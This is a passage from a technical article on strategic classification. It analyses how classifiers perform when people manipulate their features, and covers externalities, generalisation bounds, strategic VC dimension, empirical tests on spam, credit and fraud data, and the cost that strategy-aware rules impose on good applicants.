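The reported trend is therefore consistent with the theory if the tested intensities were below the level at which the weights stop growing. In that case, the cost-only classifier should catch up at much higher intensities. Hossain and colleagues could check this explanation by reporting the weights alongside the losses.

Another possible cause is the duplicate $\beta$ in their formulas for the externality, which the previous section counted only once. If the software applied it twice, the strength of the externality would be $\beta^2$, and the cost-only learner would overestimate the displacement by a factor of $1 + 2\beta^2/\alpha$. With $\alpha = \beta$, that factor is 1.2, 3 and 21 at intensities of 0.1, 1 and 10. This would produce the same trend, because the externality would hardly matter at low intensity and would dominate at high intensity.

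In the earlier result with fixed weights and two bell curves, a cost-only classifier was less accurate than a non-strategic one whenever $\beta$ exceeded $\alpha/2$. In the example here $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, yet the cost-only loss is far lower than the non-strategic loss at intensities up to 4, because the cost-only learner uses smaller weights. At intensities of 8 and above, the cost-only loss is higher. Hossain and colleagues compare the cost-only and non-strategic classifiers with the strategy-aware one in separate charts, and do not discuss which of the two is better.

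### Why the number of agents might matter

Hossain and colleagues suggest a possible reason why the non-strategic classifier improves as $k$ grows. In a larger group, each agent has less influence on the total harm, which becomes an average over more people. The harm each agent experiences is then more stable, and the equilibrium reports may be more moderate. Hossain and colleagues leave open how far reports move from the true features as $k$ grows.

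If all agents have the same gain and nobody reaches a limit, $k$ has no effect, because it does not appear in the displacement formula. So $k$ can have an effect only if agents differ, which can happen in at least two ways.

**Limits on the features.** Agents who start near the maximum can't move far, so they do less harm to the others. In the example with three classifiers, take an intensity of 3 and a non-strategic weight of 12. Good agents all report 1, a displacement of 0.5. What bad agents do depends on the group:

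- In a pair with another bad agent, each moves 0.67.
- In a pair with a good agent, a bad agent moves 0.75 and also reports 1.
- In a very large group, every bad agent moves 0.70.

If the pairs form at random, bad agents in pairs move 0.71 on average, slightly more than in a large group. The average loss is 3.50 in pairs and 3.45 in a large group. The cost-only classifier's loss is the same in both cases because its weight is only 3 and no agent reaches the maximum. The example reproduces both reported findings about $k$, although the improvement is small.

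**Differences in gain.** As the previous section showed, when gains differ, the number of agents affects how widely displacements spread around their average. If agent $i$ gains $g_i$ per point, the group's average gain is $\bar g$ and everyone moves without reaching a limit, the agent's displacement differs from the average by

$$\frac{(g_i - \bar g)\,\|\omega\|}{2\alpha + 2\beta\,\frac{k-2}{k-1}}.$$

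The denominator is $2\alpha$ in pairs and almost $2\alpha + 2\beta$ in a very large group, so displacements are more spread out in small groups. In a pair, an agent with a high gain has a partner who moves less and so causes little harm, which encourages the high-gain agent to move even further. In a large group, all agents face nearly the same average harm. This is close to the stabilising effect that Hossain and colleagues describe.

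Most of the benefit of a larger group comes from the first few additional agents. In the previous section's example, where half of the agents gain 1.2 and half gain 0.8, the standard deviation of the displacement is 0.149 in random pairs, 0.106 in groups of five and 0.100 in a very large group.

Logistic loss is convex, so an unusually high score for a bad agent adds more loss than an equally unusual low score removes, and more spread in the scores raises the average loss. With a weight of 1, the average loss differs by only about 0.001 between pairs and very large groups. But displacement grows with the weight and is multiplied by the weight again in the score, so tripling the weight makes the scores nine times as spread out. The difference in loss can then be on the order of 0.1. A non-strategic classifier with large weights would be sensitive to $k$, while a cost-only classifier with smaller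 weights would hardly react, as Hossain and colleagues observed.

Large differences in gain can also change the average displacement. If half of the agents gain 1 and half gain 0.2, the low-gain agent in a mixed pair stays honest, as in the earlier example. The average displacement over random pairs is then 0.225, compared with 0.2 in a very large group.

The effect of $k$ would be much stronger if the total harm were a sum over the other agents instead of an average. With $g = 1$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and a weight of 1, agents would then move 0.33 in pairs but only 0.05 in groups of ten. The formula in the experiment divides by $k - 1$, so it uses an average. The cost-only results also support an average, because with a sum, the actual displacement would fall far below the cost-only learner's prediction as $k$ grew, and the loss would rise.

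### What the losses leave out

Hossain and colleagues report losses but not accuracies, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions. In the example with three classifiers, the strategy-aware classifier sorts every agent correctly at every intensity in the table. The non-strategic one accepts everybody until the intensity passes 16, and the cost-only one rejects everybody until it passes 32. At an intensity of 1, both are therefore right half of the time, but the non-strategic classifier has a loss of 3.75 and the cost-only classifier has a loss of 0.65. The cost-only classifier is no more accurate than the non-strategic one at that intensity, although its low loss makes it look nearly as good as the strategy-aware one.

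An average loss also combines wrongful admissions with wrongful rejections, and a lender or a university may care more about the kind of error than about the average.

The experiment also does not test the strategy-aware classifier on honest agents. In the example, the cut-off that works well against manipulation rejects honest good agents at every intensity up to 16. At an intensity of 4, the strategy-aware classifier's loss on honest agents is 2.26, the same as the non-strategic classifier's loss on agents who manipulate. At intensities of 4 and above, the two classifiers have the same weight and differ only in the constant, so using either one on the wrong kind of agent causes equally large errors in opposite directions.

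Kolkman, Athmer and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Strategic classification made practical*, ran this kind of test on Levanon and Rosenfeld's method. They reproduced the original results with the same data and settings, then tested mixtures of users who manipulate and users who don't. The accuracy of the linear strategy-aware models fell in proportion to the number of honest users, while a recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequential data, did well whatever the mixture. Hossain and colleagues' classifier is also linear, and honest agents may reduce its accuracy even more. They don't contribute to the harm, so the agents who do manipulate would change their data more than the learner predicts.

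The simulated agents behave exactly as the strategy-aware learner assumes, and this learner is given the exact cost and externality. Only the cost-only classifier uses a partly correct model of the agents, so its results give some indication of how much worse a classifier can do when that model is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues say that further work could let the learner infer the cost and the externality from reports over repeated interactions, and could measure real costs and harms together with the people concerned.

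The experiment also tests only one form of harm, which discourages every agent from moving. The congestion externality described earlier spreads reports apart without lowering the average displacement, as long as no agent reaches a limit. Raising $\beta$ would therefore not bring agents closer to their true features, and there is no reason to expect it to improve the non-strategic classifier. The proportional externality mostly restrains large displacements, so it should help the non-strategic classifier when manipulation costs are low and make little difference when they are high.

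## Why a strategy-aware classifier keeps its performance on new data

In the experiment just described, the strategy-aware classifier's loss on new agents fell along with its loss on the training agents. Learning theory has a standard explanation for this in ordinary classifiers, but it relies on the data staying the same while the learner compares classifiers.

### The obstacle

If a classifier is fixed in advance, its average loss on a large sample is close to its expected loss on new cases. But the learner picks the classifier with the lowest training loss out of infinitely many, and that loss may be low by luck. The standard argument is that classifiers with nearly the same weights give every case nearly the same score, so a finite grid of classifiers can approximate all of them. A large enough sample then makes it unlikely that any classifier on the grid has a training loss far below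 its expected loss.

If agents respond to the classifier, a tiny change in its weights may change their reports a great deal. Suppose an agent has a single feature, with a true value of 0.3 and a maximum of 1. It gains 1 for each point of score and loses 1 for each unit it moves its report. With a weight of 0.99, the agent would lose more than it gained by moving, so it reports 0.3 and scores 0.297. With a weight of 1.01, it gains slightly more than it loses, so it reports 1 and scores 1.01. No grid of weights, however fine, can represent the classifiers on both sides of this jump.

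Podimata notes that in many of the settings that motivate this field, the learner's loss is not smooth once it includes the agents' responses. Externalities could make it even less smooth, because a jump in one agent's report changes the best reports of the others. If the agents' game had several equilibria, a small change in the classifier's weights could also move the whole group from one equilibrium to another.

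### Why equilibrium reports move smoothly

Hossain and colleagues avoid such jumps by making assumptions about cost and harm that give the game's potential function a single peak. Under squared-distance cost with $\alpha = 1$, the agent in the example reports 0.795 at a weight of 0.99 and 0.805 at a weight of 1.01, so its score rises only from 0.787 to 0.813.

They prove this in general in their Lemma 1. Let the weights change by a small distance $\Delta$, and let $D$ be the distance between the old and new equilibrium reports, taking all agents together.

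1. The potential curves downwards in every direction. If its curvature is at least $2c$ everywhere, then under the old weights the new reports lie at least $cD^2$ below the old peak.
2. Changing the weights tilts the potential. The tilt can raise the new reports relative to the old ones by at most $\gamma\Delta D$, where $\gamma$ limits how fast the potential's slope changes with the weights.
3. Under the new weights, the new reports are the peak, so the tilt must have made up the whole shortfall. Therefore $cD^2 \le \gamma\Delta D$.

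Dividing by $cD$ gives

$$D \le \eta\,\Delta, \qquad \eta = \frac{\gamma}{c}.$$

The constant $\eta$ is the most the reports can move per unit of change in the weights. The letters $c$ and $\gamma$ had other meanings in earlier sections. Hossain and colleagues define $c$ as half the smallest eigenvalue of the potential's matrix of second derivatives. All of these eigenvalues are negative, so the argument instead needs half the absolute value of the one closest to zero.

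With cost alone and one agent, the curvature is $2\alpha$ in every direction, so $c = \alpha$. In the lemma, $\gamma$ is the agent's gain per point, $g$, plus 1, which gives $\eta = (g+1)/\alpha$. By the displacement formula, the report is $x + g\omega/(2\alpha)$, so it moves by exactly $g/(2\alpha)$ per unit of change in the weights. For $g = 1$, the lemma's constant is four times this value. One factor of 2 arises because the argument uses only the curvature under the old weights. The other comes from the added 1, which allows for an approximation error that doesn't occur when gains are linear in the weights.

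Both constants are inversely proportional to the cost intensity, so reports are steadier when manipulation is more costly. Externalities can also steady them. With the harm used in the experiment and equal gains, the exact constant for each agent is $g/(2\alpha + 4\beta)$. The lemma's constant reflects less of this effect because it depends on the direction in which the potential curves least. The curvature in that direction is $2\alpha$ in pairs and close to $2\alpha + 2\beta$ in large groups. In pairs with $\alpha = \beta$, the externality cuts the actual movement to a third but doesn't change the lemma's constant.

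### From smooth reports to a sample size

The learner's training set consists of $n$ independent groups of agents. Each group's size is random, up to some maximum, and the loss on a group is its members' average loss at equilibrium.

1. **Nearby classifiers have similar losses.** If the weights change by $\Delta$, the loss on any group changes by at most $\lambda(d + \eta r)\Delta$. The $d$ accounts for the new weights applied to the old reports, and $\eta r$ accounts for the movement of the reports.
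2. **A grid stands in for all classifiers.** With at most $(2r\sqrt d/\zeta)^d$ classifiers, the learner can cover the whole class so that every classifier is within $\zeta$ of one on the grid. Choosing $\zeta = \varepsilon/\big(8\lambda(d+\eta r)\big)$ keeps the difference in loss between a classifier and its stand-in to $\varepsilon/8$, both on the sample and in expectation.
3. **The sample is accurate for each classifier on the grid.** *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how often the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value. Here, the probability of an error of $\varepsilon/4$ or more is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$.
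4. **It is accurate for all of them at once.** The probability that at least one grid classifier has such an error is at most the number of grid classifiers times this figure.
5. **The grid's accuracy carries over.** If no grid classifier is off by $\varepsilon/4$, then no classifier in the class is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier with the lowest training loss may look up to $\varepsilon/2$ better than it is, and the truly best one up to $\varepsilon/2$ worse, so the learner's choice is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best.

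Requiring the probability in step 4 to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\, d \,\ln\frac{16\, r\sqrt d\;\lambda\,(d+\eta r)}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \ln\frac{2}{\delta} \,\right].$$

The symbols are:

- $n$, the number of groups in the training set;
- $\varepsilon$, the most by which the learner's classifier may fall short of the best one in the class, in expected loss;
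- $\delta$, the probability with which the guarantee may fail;
- $d$, the number of features, each between 0 and 1;
- $r$, the greatest length allowed for the list of weights;
- $\lambda$, the most that the loss changes per point of score, which is 1 for the hinge and logistic losses;
- $\eta$, the constant from Lemma 1.

In the paper's version of the theorem, the sample size doesn't depend on $\delta$, only one of the two terms is multiplied by $8/\varepsilon^2$, and an undefined $\gamma$ appears where $r\sqrt d$ belongs. These differences are probably misprints, because the steps of the proof lead to the formula above. The proof also switches between two ways of measuring the distance between weights, but it works if straight-line distance is used throughout.

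The theorem also leaves out the assumption that losses span a range of at most 1, which this form of Hoeffding's inequality needs. If they span a range of $B$, the required sample is $B^2$ times as large. For the logistic loss, $B$ can be as large as $r\sqrt d$, since scores lie between $-r\sqrt d$ and $r\sqrt d$. In the earlier example with one feature and weights of up to 12, this would multiply the sample by 144.

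### How little the cost changes the bound

Take two features, $r = \lambda = g = 1$, one agent per group, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and assume that the losses span a range of 1. (With the logistic loss, all the sample sizes below would double.)

| Cost intensity, $\alpha$ | $\eta$ from Lemma 1 | Groups needed | Exact constant | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 16,600 | 5 | 14,700 |
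| 1 | 2 | 13,800 | 0.5 | 13,100 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 12,900 | 0.05 | 12,800 |
| Too high to move | 0 | 12,700 | 0 | 12,700 |

Raising the cost intensity from 1 to 10 divides $\eta$ by ten but lowers the required sample by only 7%. The constant affects only the fineness of the grid, which shrinks from about 819,000 classifiers to about 248,000, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers. A single classifier would need about 3,000 groups, and covering all 819,000 multiplies that requirement by less than five.

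Hossain and colleagues observed that the gap between training and validation loss seemed to shrink as cost and externality increased. The theorem's upper limit on the generalisation gap also shrinks, but only slightly. With 13,800 groups, it falls from 0.050 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.048 at $\alpha = 10$.

In the simplest case, the cost of manipulation has no effect on the gap between training loss and loss on new data. If agents have equal gains and no report reaches a limit, manipulation raises every score by the same amount, as in the earlier examples, and a learner who can choose any constant can cancel the rise. The learner then has the same scoring rules available at every cost, so the best training loss and the gap are also the same. If the gap does shrink with cost, the cause must be something this case leaves out, such as limits on the features or a score without a constant.

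The size of the groups has little effect on the bound either. With $k$ agents of equal gain, $\gamma$ becomes $g\sqrt k + 1$, because the distance $D$ combines the movement of all $k$ agents. Raising the maximum group size from 1 to 100 increases the number of groups required at $\alpha = 1$ from 13,800 to 15,700. Part of this increase is unnecessary, because the proof drops a factor of $1/\sqrt k$ that comes from averaging the loss within the group.

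However, $n$ counts groups, not people. Agents in a group affect one another's reports, so the proof treats their average loss as one observation. For example, 13,800 groups of ten contain 138,000 agents. In the experiment, Hossain and colleagues drew groups repeatedly from one training set, so the groups could share members. Because the theorem assumes independent groups, it doesn't strictly apply to their loss curves.

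### Which agents the guarantee covers

The theorem applies only if new agents come from the same source as the training agents, form groups whose sizes follow the same distribution, have the gains, costs and externalities the learner assumed, and reach the equilibrium. The learner must also know the true features of the training agents, since it computes the equilibrium from them.

More data cannot correct a wrong assumption about behaviour. In the earlier bell-curve example with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the cost-only learner predicts an accuracy of 84.1% but achieves 77.2%. Training it on a million more cases would only bring its estimate closer to 84.1%, because it replaces each honest report with a prediction based on the same wrong assumption. A later section covers agents who don't behave as assumed.

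The bound on the generalisation gap holds for every classifier in the class, including one trained on honest reports. A learner can therefore reliably estimate the non-strategic classifier's loss in deployment by computing equilibrium reports for a large sample and measuring the classifier's loss on them. The non-strategic learner mistakenly estimates this loss from honest reports.

The limit on the gap is also useful when training stops at a local minimum. The classifier may be far from the best one, but its training loss is still close to its loss on new agents.

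### Counting decisions instead of measuring losses

The theorem doesn't cover the error rate, because the 0–1 loss jumps when a score crosses zero. For yes/no decisions, learning theory uses the *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of cases that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. With two features, straight lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers with $d$ features, it is $d+1$. A class is learnable if enough data bring the learner close to the best classifier in the class, whatever the source of the data. This is true exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

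Zhang and Conitzer (2021) prove in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* that ordinary training, which minimises error on honest data, has no useful guarantee of this kind when agents manipulate. In the books example, the learner sets a bar of 100 no matter how many honest cases it has, although a bar of 150 would do far better under manipulation. Zhang and Conitzer also show that training on anticipated reports needs about as few cases as any method could.

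*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* counts the patterns of decisions that agents receive after their best responses. The *strategic VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of agents for whom these decisions can form every possible pattern. If it is $v$, a sample of the order of $(v + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

For linear classifiers, the strategic VC dimension depends on how agents' costs differ:

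- **The same cost for everyone.** If the cost is a distance, the strategic VC dimension is $d+1$, exactly as on honest data. This holds even if some agents value acceptance more than others and some prefer rejection. A change in the cost intensity therefore leaves the bound as it is.
- **Some changes are free.** Each independent direction in which agents can move at no cost lowers the dimension by 1. When agents can freely trade one of two features for the other, it falls from 3 to 2. The classifier is easier to learn because manipulation has destroyed some of the information it could have used, so its best accuracy may be low.
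- **A different kind of distance for each agent.** The strategic VC dimension can be infinite, even with two features and equal gains.

The proof of the last result places a point on a circle for every possible pattern of decisions on $n$ agents. Each agent can reach exactly the points whose patterns accept it and the area between them. A straight line that separates one point from the others accepts exactly the agents that the point's pattern accepts. Since there is such a line for every pattern, no amount of data is enough for every possible population.

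Differences in the level of cost do much less harm, because an agent whose costs are twice as high behaves like one who values acceptance half as much. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) uses the strategic VC dimension for groups whose costs differ by a constant factor.

The best classifier can be hard to compute even with enough data. Finding a linear classifier that sorts all agents correctly after manipulation is NP-hard, even when one exists, if agents' gains from acceptance can vary arbitrarily. An efficient method exists if all agents have the same cost function and every bad agent gains at least as much from acceptance as any good agent.

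### Which classes stay learnable

Whether a learnable class stays learnable under manipulation depends on which moves agents can make. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which any agent can report anything. A classifier that accepts even one report then accepts every bad agent. So no class is learnable for every set of possible moves, unless each of its classifiers accepts everyone or rejects everyone.

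Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, prove that if each agent can choose from at most $q$ other reports, every learnable class stays learnable but needs a sample about $\log q$ times as large. With 1,000 possible reports, this means roughly ten times as many cases.

This is true even if the learner sees people's features only after they have had a chance to manipulate them. While it collects data, it can publish a rule that accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to manipulate, so the learner can record honest features. A learner that has to make good decisions from the first agent on can't do this, and the number of mistakes it may have to make grows in proportion to $q$ instead of $\log q$. If the learner doesn't know the possible moves but has a finite list of candidates, the class is still learnable, but the learner needs extra data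 that grow with the logarithm of the list's length.

*Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) uses a loss that also counts an error whenever a rejected agent could be accepted by manipulating their data, even if the agent deserves to be accepted. For this loss, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning but isn't always necessary.

Most models with a cost function let agents choose among infinitely many reports, so the result with $q$ moves doesn't apply. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found that manipulation can lower a non-linear class's VC dimension from infinity to zero, or raise it. They could not find a learnable class that manipulation made unlearnable, and conjectured that none exists when the cost is a distance.

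Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) disproved this in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* with a class of classifiers that use a single feature. A small version of the class has four classifiers, each accepting only a few isolated values. Two agents have true feature values of 1.33 and 2.33, and each can change its value by up to 1/3.

| Values the classifier accepts | Agent at 1.33 | Agent at 2.33 |
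|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1.1 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 2.01 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | Accepted | Accepted |

No two classifiers accept the same value, so on honest data the class cannot label even two cases in every possible way, and its VC dimension is 1. Under manipulation, the small difference between values like 1.1 and 1.11 no longer matters, and the four classifiers produce all four possible labelings of two agents. The same construction works for any number of agents. Filmus and colleagues build a single class whose VC dimension is infinite under manipulation, however small the distance that agents can move.

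Such a class is artificial. Filmus and colleagues also prove that a class stays learnable if fixed formulas made of arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms describe both the classifiers and the agents' possible moves. This covers nearly all classifiers in practical use, including decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions, as well as the usual distances. Costs can differ between agents, as long as a formula gives each agent's possible moves from its features. The result doesn't cover the circle construction, because the number of corners in each agent's area doubles with every agent added.

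Zhang and Conitzer give a sample size for learning rules under which nobody gains by manipulating, and it doesn't depend on the class of rules the learner starts from. Suppose that households can freely claim to own more books than they do. A rule that accepts some number of books must then also accept every smaller number, or households with fewer books would exaggerate. The only such rules accept everyone up to some limit, whether the learner began with simple cut-offs or a neural network. Restricting the learner to these rules doesn't reduce the accuracy it can achieve if every agent who can pass for a second agent can also pass for anyone the second can pass for.

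All of these guarantees assume that manipulation leaves the label unchanged. Filmus and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Attias and colleagues that a class with finite VC dimension can become unlearnable when agents who change their features also change their labels. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves a guarantee for such agents, but it requires the learner to know the probability of a good label at any features an agent might move to.

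## Accuracy gaps on other data, and who pays to close them

The guarantees in the previous section limit how far a classifier's loss on new agents can differ from its loss on a sample, but they don't determine how much accuracy strategy-aware training recovers on a given dataset. Researchers have measured this on spam, credit, fraud, company and employment data, nearly always with simulated manipulation, though one team paid real people to manipulate. Accuracy leaves out what good applicants spend to be accepted.

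### Spam reviews

The Apontador data from the first section contain 7,076 reviews, half of them spam. Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 most informative of 60 features and rescaled each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They wrote the cost function by hand. Removing a link, removing a phone number and gaining followers each have a cost coefficient of 1, and adding words or capital letters has a coefficient of 0.1. They call these values "rather arbitrary".

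Hardt and colleagues tested their classifier on posters whose manipulation costs differed from those assumed in training. The true cost included a squared-distance term that the learner ignored, and the learner's coefficients contained random errors. In one test, the assumed cost pointed about 23 degrees away from the true one. They report that their classifier did better than a linear support vector machine trained on honest reviews, even when posters manipulated only a little and the cost model was badly wrong, but they show the accuracies only in charts.

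Their method ranks reviews by the assumed cost alone, so it can't use a feature that separates spam from real reviews but doesn't affect that cost. To recover some of this information, they built hybrids by mixing the support vector machine's weights into the assumed cost. At one extreme, the hybrid is the support vector machine with a shifted cut-off. Over a wide range of settings, the hybrids were more accurate than the original method.

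Hardt and colleagues' method did worse when Levanon and Rosenfeld reran this test. The non-strategic classifier's accuracy fell from 81% on honest reviews to about 54% on manipulated ones, and Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method, SERM, brought it back to about 80%. Hardt and colleagues' method reached about 69% when the true cost was almost purely linear, as the method assumes. As the cost's squared term grew, the method's accuracy fell quickly to 50%, slightly below that of the non-strategic classifier.

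The method sets its threshold on the assumption that posters can raise a review's weighted feature total by up to 2. With the published coefficients, a poster can spread that rise over eleven features by changing each one slightly, and squared distance adds very little to the cost when the changes are small. If squared distance makes up 30% of the cost function, the poster can raise the total by about 2.6. The threshold is then too low and more spam gets through, which may explain the fall to 50%, the accuracy of a filter that accepts everything.

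Levanon and Rosenfeld's posters could also change their features much more. Levanon and Rosenfeld divided every rescaled feature by the square root of 15. If they kept the same coefficients, their posters could move nearly eight times as far as those in another of Hardt and colleagues' tests, which fixed the amount of manipulation and varied the error in the assumed cost. The two results are therefore compatible, because a rough cost model can beat no cost model when manipulation is moderate and fail when it is extreme.

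### Credit, fraud and company accounts

Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested linear classifiers on two other public datasets, one of credit card customers, some of whom defaulted, and one of genuine and fraudulent card transactions. They set the cost of manipulation to the squared distance multiplied by 0.5, 1 or 2. At all three costs and on every dataset, SERM was clearly more accurate than the non-strategic classifier and came close to the accuracy possible on unmanipulated data. These results also appear only in a chart.

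The three cost levels cover a narrow range, and all of them allow heavy manipulation. Agents gain 2 from acceptance, so they can move a distance of about 2, 1.4 or 1. Even at the highest cost, an agent can move as far as a typical case lies from the centre of the data, which is 1 after rescaling. The tests therefore don't show whether strategy-aware training is worth the trouble when agents can move only slightly. In the bell-curve example, the non-strategic classifier lost less than one point in that case.

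The samples were also deliberately balanced. The fraud data contain about 284,000 transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent, and the test used those 492 and an equal number of genuine ones. On the full data, a classifier that accepted every transaction would be right 99.8% of the time, so manipulation would barely lower accuracy. A bank would need to weigh the frauds it misses against the genuine customers it blocks.

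The bankruptcy test mentioned earlier used data on 422 firms over up to 14 periods. Levanon and Rosenfeld compared two recurrent neural networks, one trained with SERM and the other on honest accounts. SERM did better by roughly 15% whether the networks saw one period or several, and nearly matched the honest benchmark once they saw at least two. Each test set contains a fifth of the firms, only about 84, so a single firm changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point. Averaging over several random splits reduces this noise.

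### A simple correction after training

If every agent can move the same distance, a learner can train on honest data and then shift the boundary, as an earlier section explained. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* tests this correction on four datasets: crime rates in US communities, arrest records from Florida, German credit data and the records of 299 heart failure patients. Agents belong to groups defined by race or sex, and the measure is the error rate in the group with the highest error. The paper compares three linear learners:

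- a non-strategic one;
- one that trains on honest data and then shifts the boundary by the average distance agents can move;
- one that takes manipulation into account throughout training.

With equal manipulation budgets, the non-strategic learner's results were on average 20% worse than the others' on three datasets and 50% worse on the heart data. The simple shift did about as well as the full method on every dataset except communities.

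This changed when small groups had larger budgets than large ones. The shifted classifier's worst-group error was then up to 2.17 times that of the full method on the heart data, 1.42 times on the credit data and 1.17 times on the arrest data. The average budget mostly reflects the large groups, so the shift is too small for anyone who can move further.

The two bell curves from earlier sections show the trade-off between overall and worst-group accuracy. Suppose that 80% of agents can't move at all and 20% can move a distance of 2. A cut-off at the average distance, 0.4, correctly classifies 82.2% of the large group but only 63.5% of the small one. The cut-off that minimizes the worst group's error is 1, which correctly classifies 73.9% of each group but lowers overall accuracy from 78.5% to 73.9%. So the full method's advantage on worst-group error doesn't imply an advantage on overall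 accuracy. In a separate test of that trade-off, the full method usually did at least as well as the others on both measures, but the classifiers it found differed little from one another.

### Hiding part of the rule

The learners discussed so far publish their whole rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, the learner publishes several possible rules and applies one of them. The paper assumes that agents are cautious, so they change their data only if the change gets them accepted under every published rule.

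Hiding only the cut-off does little to improve accuracy. In the bell-curve example at $c = 1$, suppose the university announces that the cut-off lies between 0 and 1 but privately uses 0. For an agent below 0, reaching 1 isn't worth the manipulation cost, so it stays put and fails. Accuracy is 84.1%, the same as with a published cut-off of 1. Agents between 0 and 1 still incur the manipulation cost of reaching 1, although they would have passed anyway. The paper proves that hiding the cut-off is equivalent to raising the manipulation cost, so hiding it can't improve on the best accuracy that a linear classifier reaches on unmanipulated data.

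Hiding the classifier's weights can raise accuracy. The paper's synthetic data have two classes that no single straight line separates. The non-strategic classifier is right 62.9% of the time and the standard strategy-aware one 88.4%. When agents know only that the rule is one of two, accuracy rises to 94.5%, and with three possible rules it reaches 99.2%. In the three-rule case, the rule actually applied is the same as the non-strategic one. The two decoys stop bad agents from moving, while good agents whom the applied rule would otherwise reject can still reach the area that all three rules accept. This result depends on agents being cautious, because one who guesses the true rule could be accepted without satisfying the decoys.

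A second test used census data from Alabama to predict whether people were employed. The learner announced a range for each weight, and a regulator limited the width of the ranges. When the limit was strict, the new method was no better than a strategy-aware classifier with ranges added afterwards. As the limit loosened, the new method's accuracy rose and then levelled off, because the learner stopped using the extra width. The accuracy of the classifier with ranges added afterwards soon fell to 50%. The simulated cost treated all seven features alike, including age, so this test also gives little evidence of what real applicants would do.

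### Paying people to manipulate

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them based on that use. The app imitated digital lenders, who turn phone use into credit scores and whose customers have learned which habits raise their credit limits.

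The appendix to a later version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describes the procedure. Each week, the app assigned every participant a random challenge of one of three kinds:

- **Nothing to do.** Participants received 50 Kenyan shillings and used their phones as usual. These weeks supplied the honest data.
- **Change one habit.** For example, the app paid 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening, up to a total of 1,000 shillings (about 10 US dollars at the time). The rates were random, so the responses revealed how costly each habit was to change.
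- **Look like a certain type of person.** Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they were, say, high earners. The app used either a standard prediction rule or a strategy-robust one. At random, it either kept the rule secret or disclosed the formula along with sliders for trying out different habits.

The strategy-robust rule comes from a model close to the one for score-seeking agents, in which a participant changes a habit by roughly the payment per action divided by that habit's cost coefficient. One extra US cent per text sent is estimated to lead to about 30 more texts a week. One cent per outgoing call would lead to about two more calls, and one cent per incoming call to fewer than one. Complicated measures, such as the variation in call length, were harder to change than simple ones, such as average call length. The robust rule puts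 less weight on habits that are easy to change.

Disclosing the rule lowered predictive performance by 23% on average for standard methods and by about 8% for the strategy-robust ones. These are relative changes, so they aren't comparable with the accuracy points in the simulations. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that a policymaker can disclose the rule in this setting and lose no more than 8% of predictive performance.

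This is stronger evidence than any simulation in one respect, because people chose how to respond and didn't have to behave as the model assumed. But the sums at stake were small, and the participants were smartphone owners who could travel to a laboratory in Nairobi. The analysis also covers only the weeks in which participants accepted the challenge and uploaded their data.

The gain also depends on what the rule predicts. The appendix's errors for the final rules are calculated from the estimated behaviour, not observed. Disclosure raises the standard rule's error by 8.5% when it predicts income, but by 0.3% when it predicts intelligence, as measured by a puzzle test. The robust rule's error rises by 0.2% for income and hardly at all for intelligence.

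A learner who can't run months of experiments might ask people what they would do. Björkegren and colleagues tried this, and the answers implied that sending more texts was about 100 times as costly as their experiment showed, and making more calls about 11 times as costly. A robust rule built on the survey costs still did much better than the standard one, and its calculated error rose by 1.9% for income.

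### What good applicants pay

A strategy-aware classifier keeps bad agents out by setting a threshold that good agents must incur a cost to reach. Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* as the average, over good agents, of the lowest cost of being accepted. The average includes this cost even when it exceeds what acceptance is worth to the agent.

In the bell-curve example at $c = 1$, acceptance is worth 1 and the social burden depends on the cut-off as follows.

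| Published cut-off | Accuracy | Good agents who get in | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (non-strategic) | 73.9% | 97.7% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 93.3% | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 83.4% | 89.4% | 0.29 |
| 1 (strategy-aware) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 73.9% | 50.0% | 1.08 |

The most accurate cut-off is about 10 points more accurate than the non-strategic one, but its burden is nearly five times as large. Cut-offs of 0 and 2 are equally accurate, but half of the bad agents get in at 0, while half of the good agents stay out at 2 and the burden is 13 times as large. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan may prefer the cut-off of 2, against the interests of the applicants it turns away.

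The same contrast appears in the synthetic test of *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*. The non-strategic classifier's only mistakes are accepting bad agents, while the standard strategy-aware classifier's only mistakes are rejecting good ones. Using three possible rules reduces both kinds of mistake, and the burden is lower than with the standard strategy-aware classifier. But for a fixed rule, each extra decoy can only raise the burden, because agents have to satisfy one more requirement. In the paper's tests on bell-curve data, where the learner could change the rule along with the decoys, the burden first fell and then rose moderately as the number of possible rules grew.

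### Groups with higher costs

Some applicants can manipulate their data more easily than others. A family that can afford a tutor may raise a child's test score without making the child much better prepared for university, while an equally able child without a tutor scores lower.

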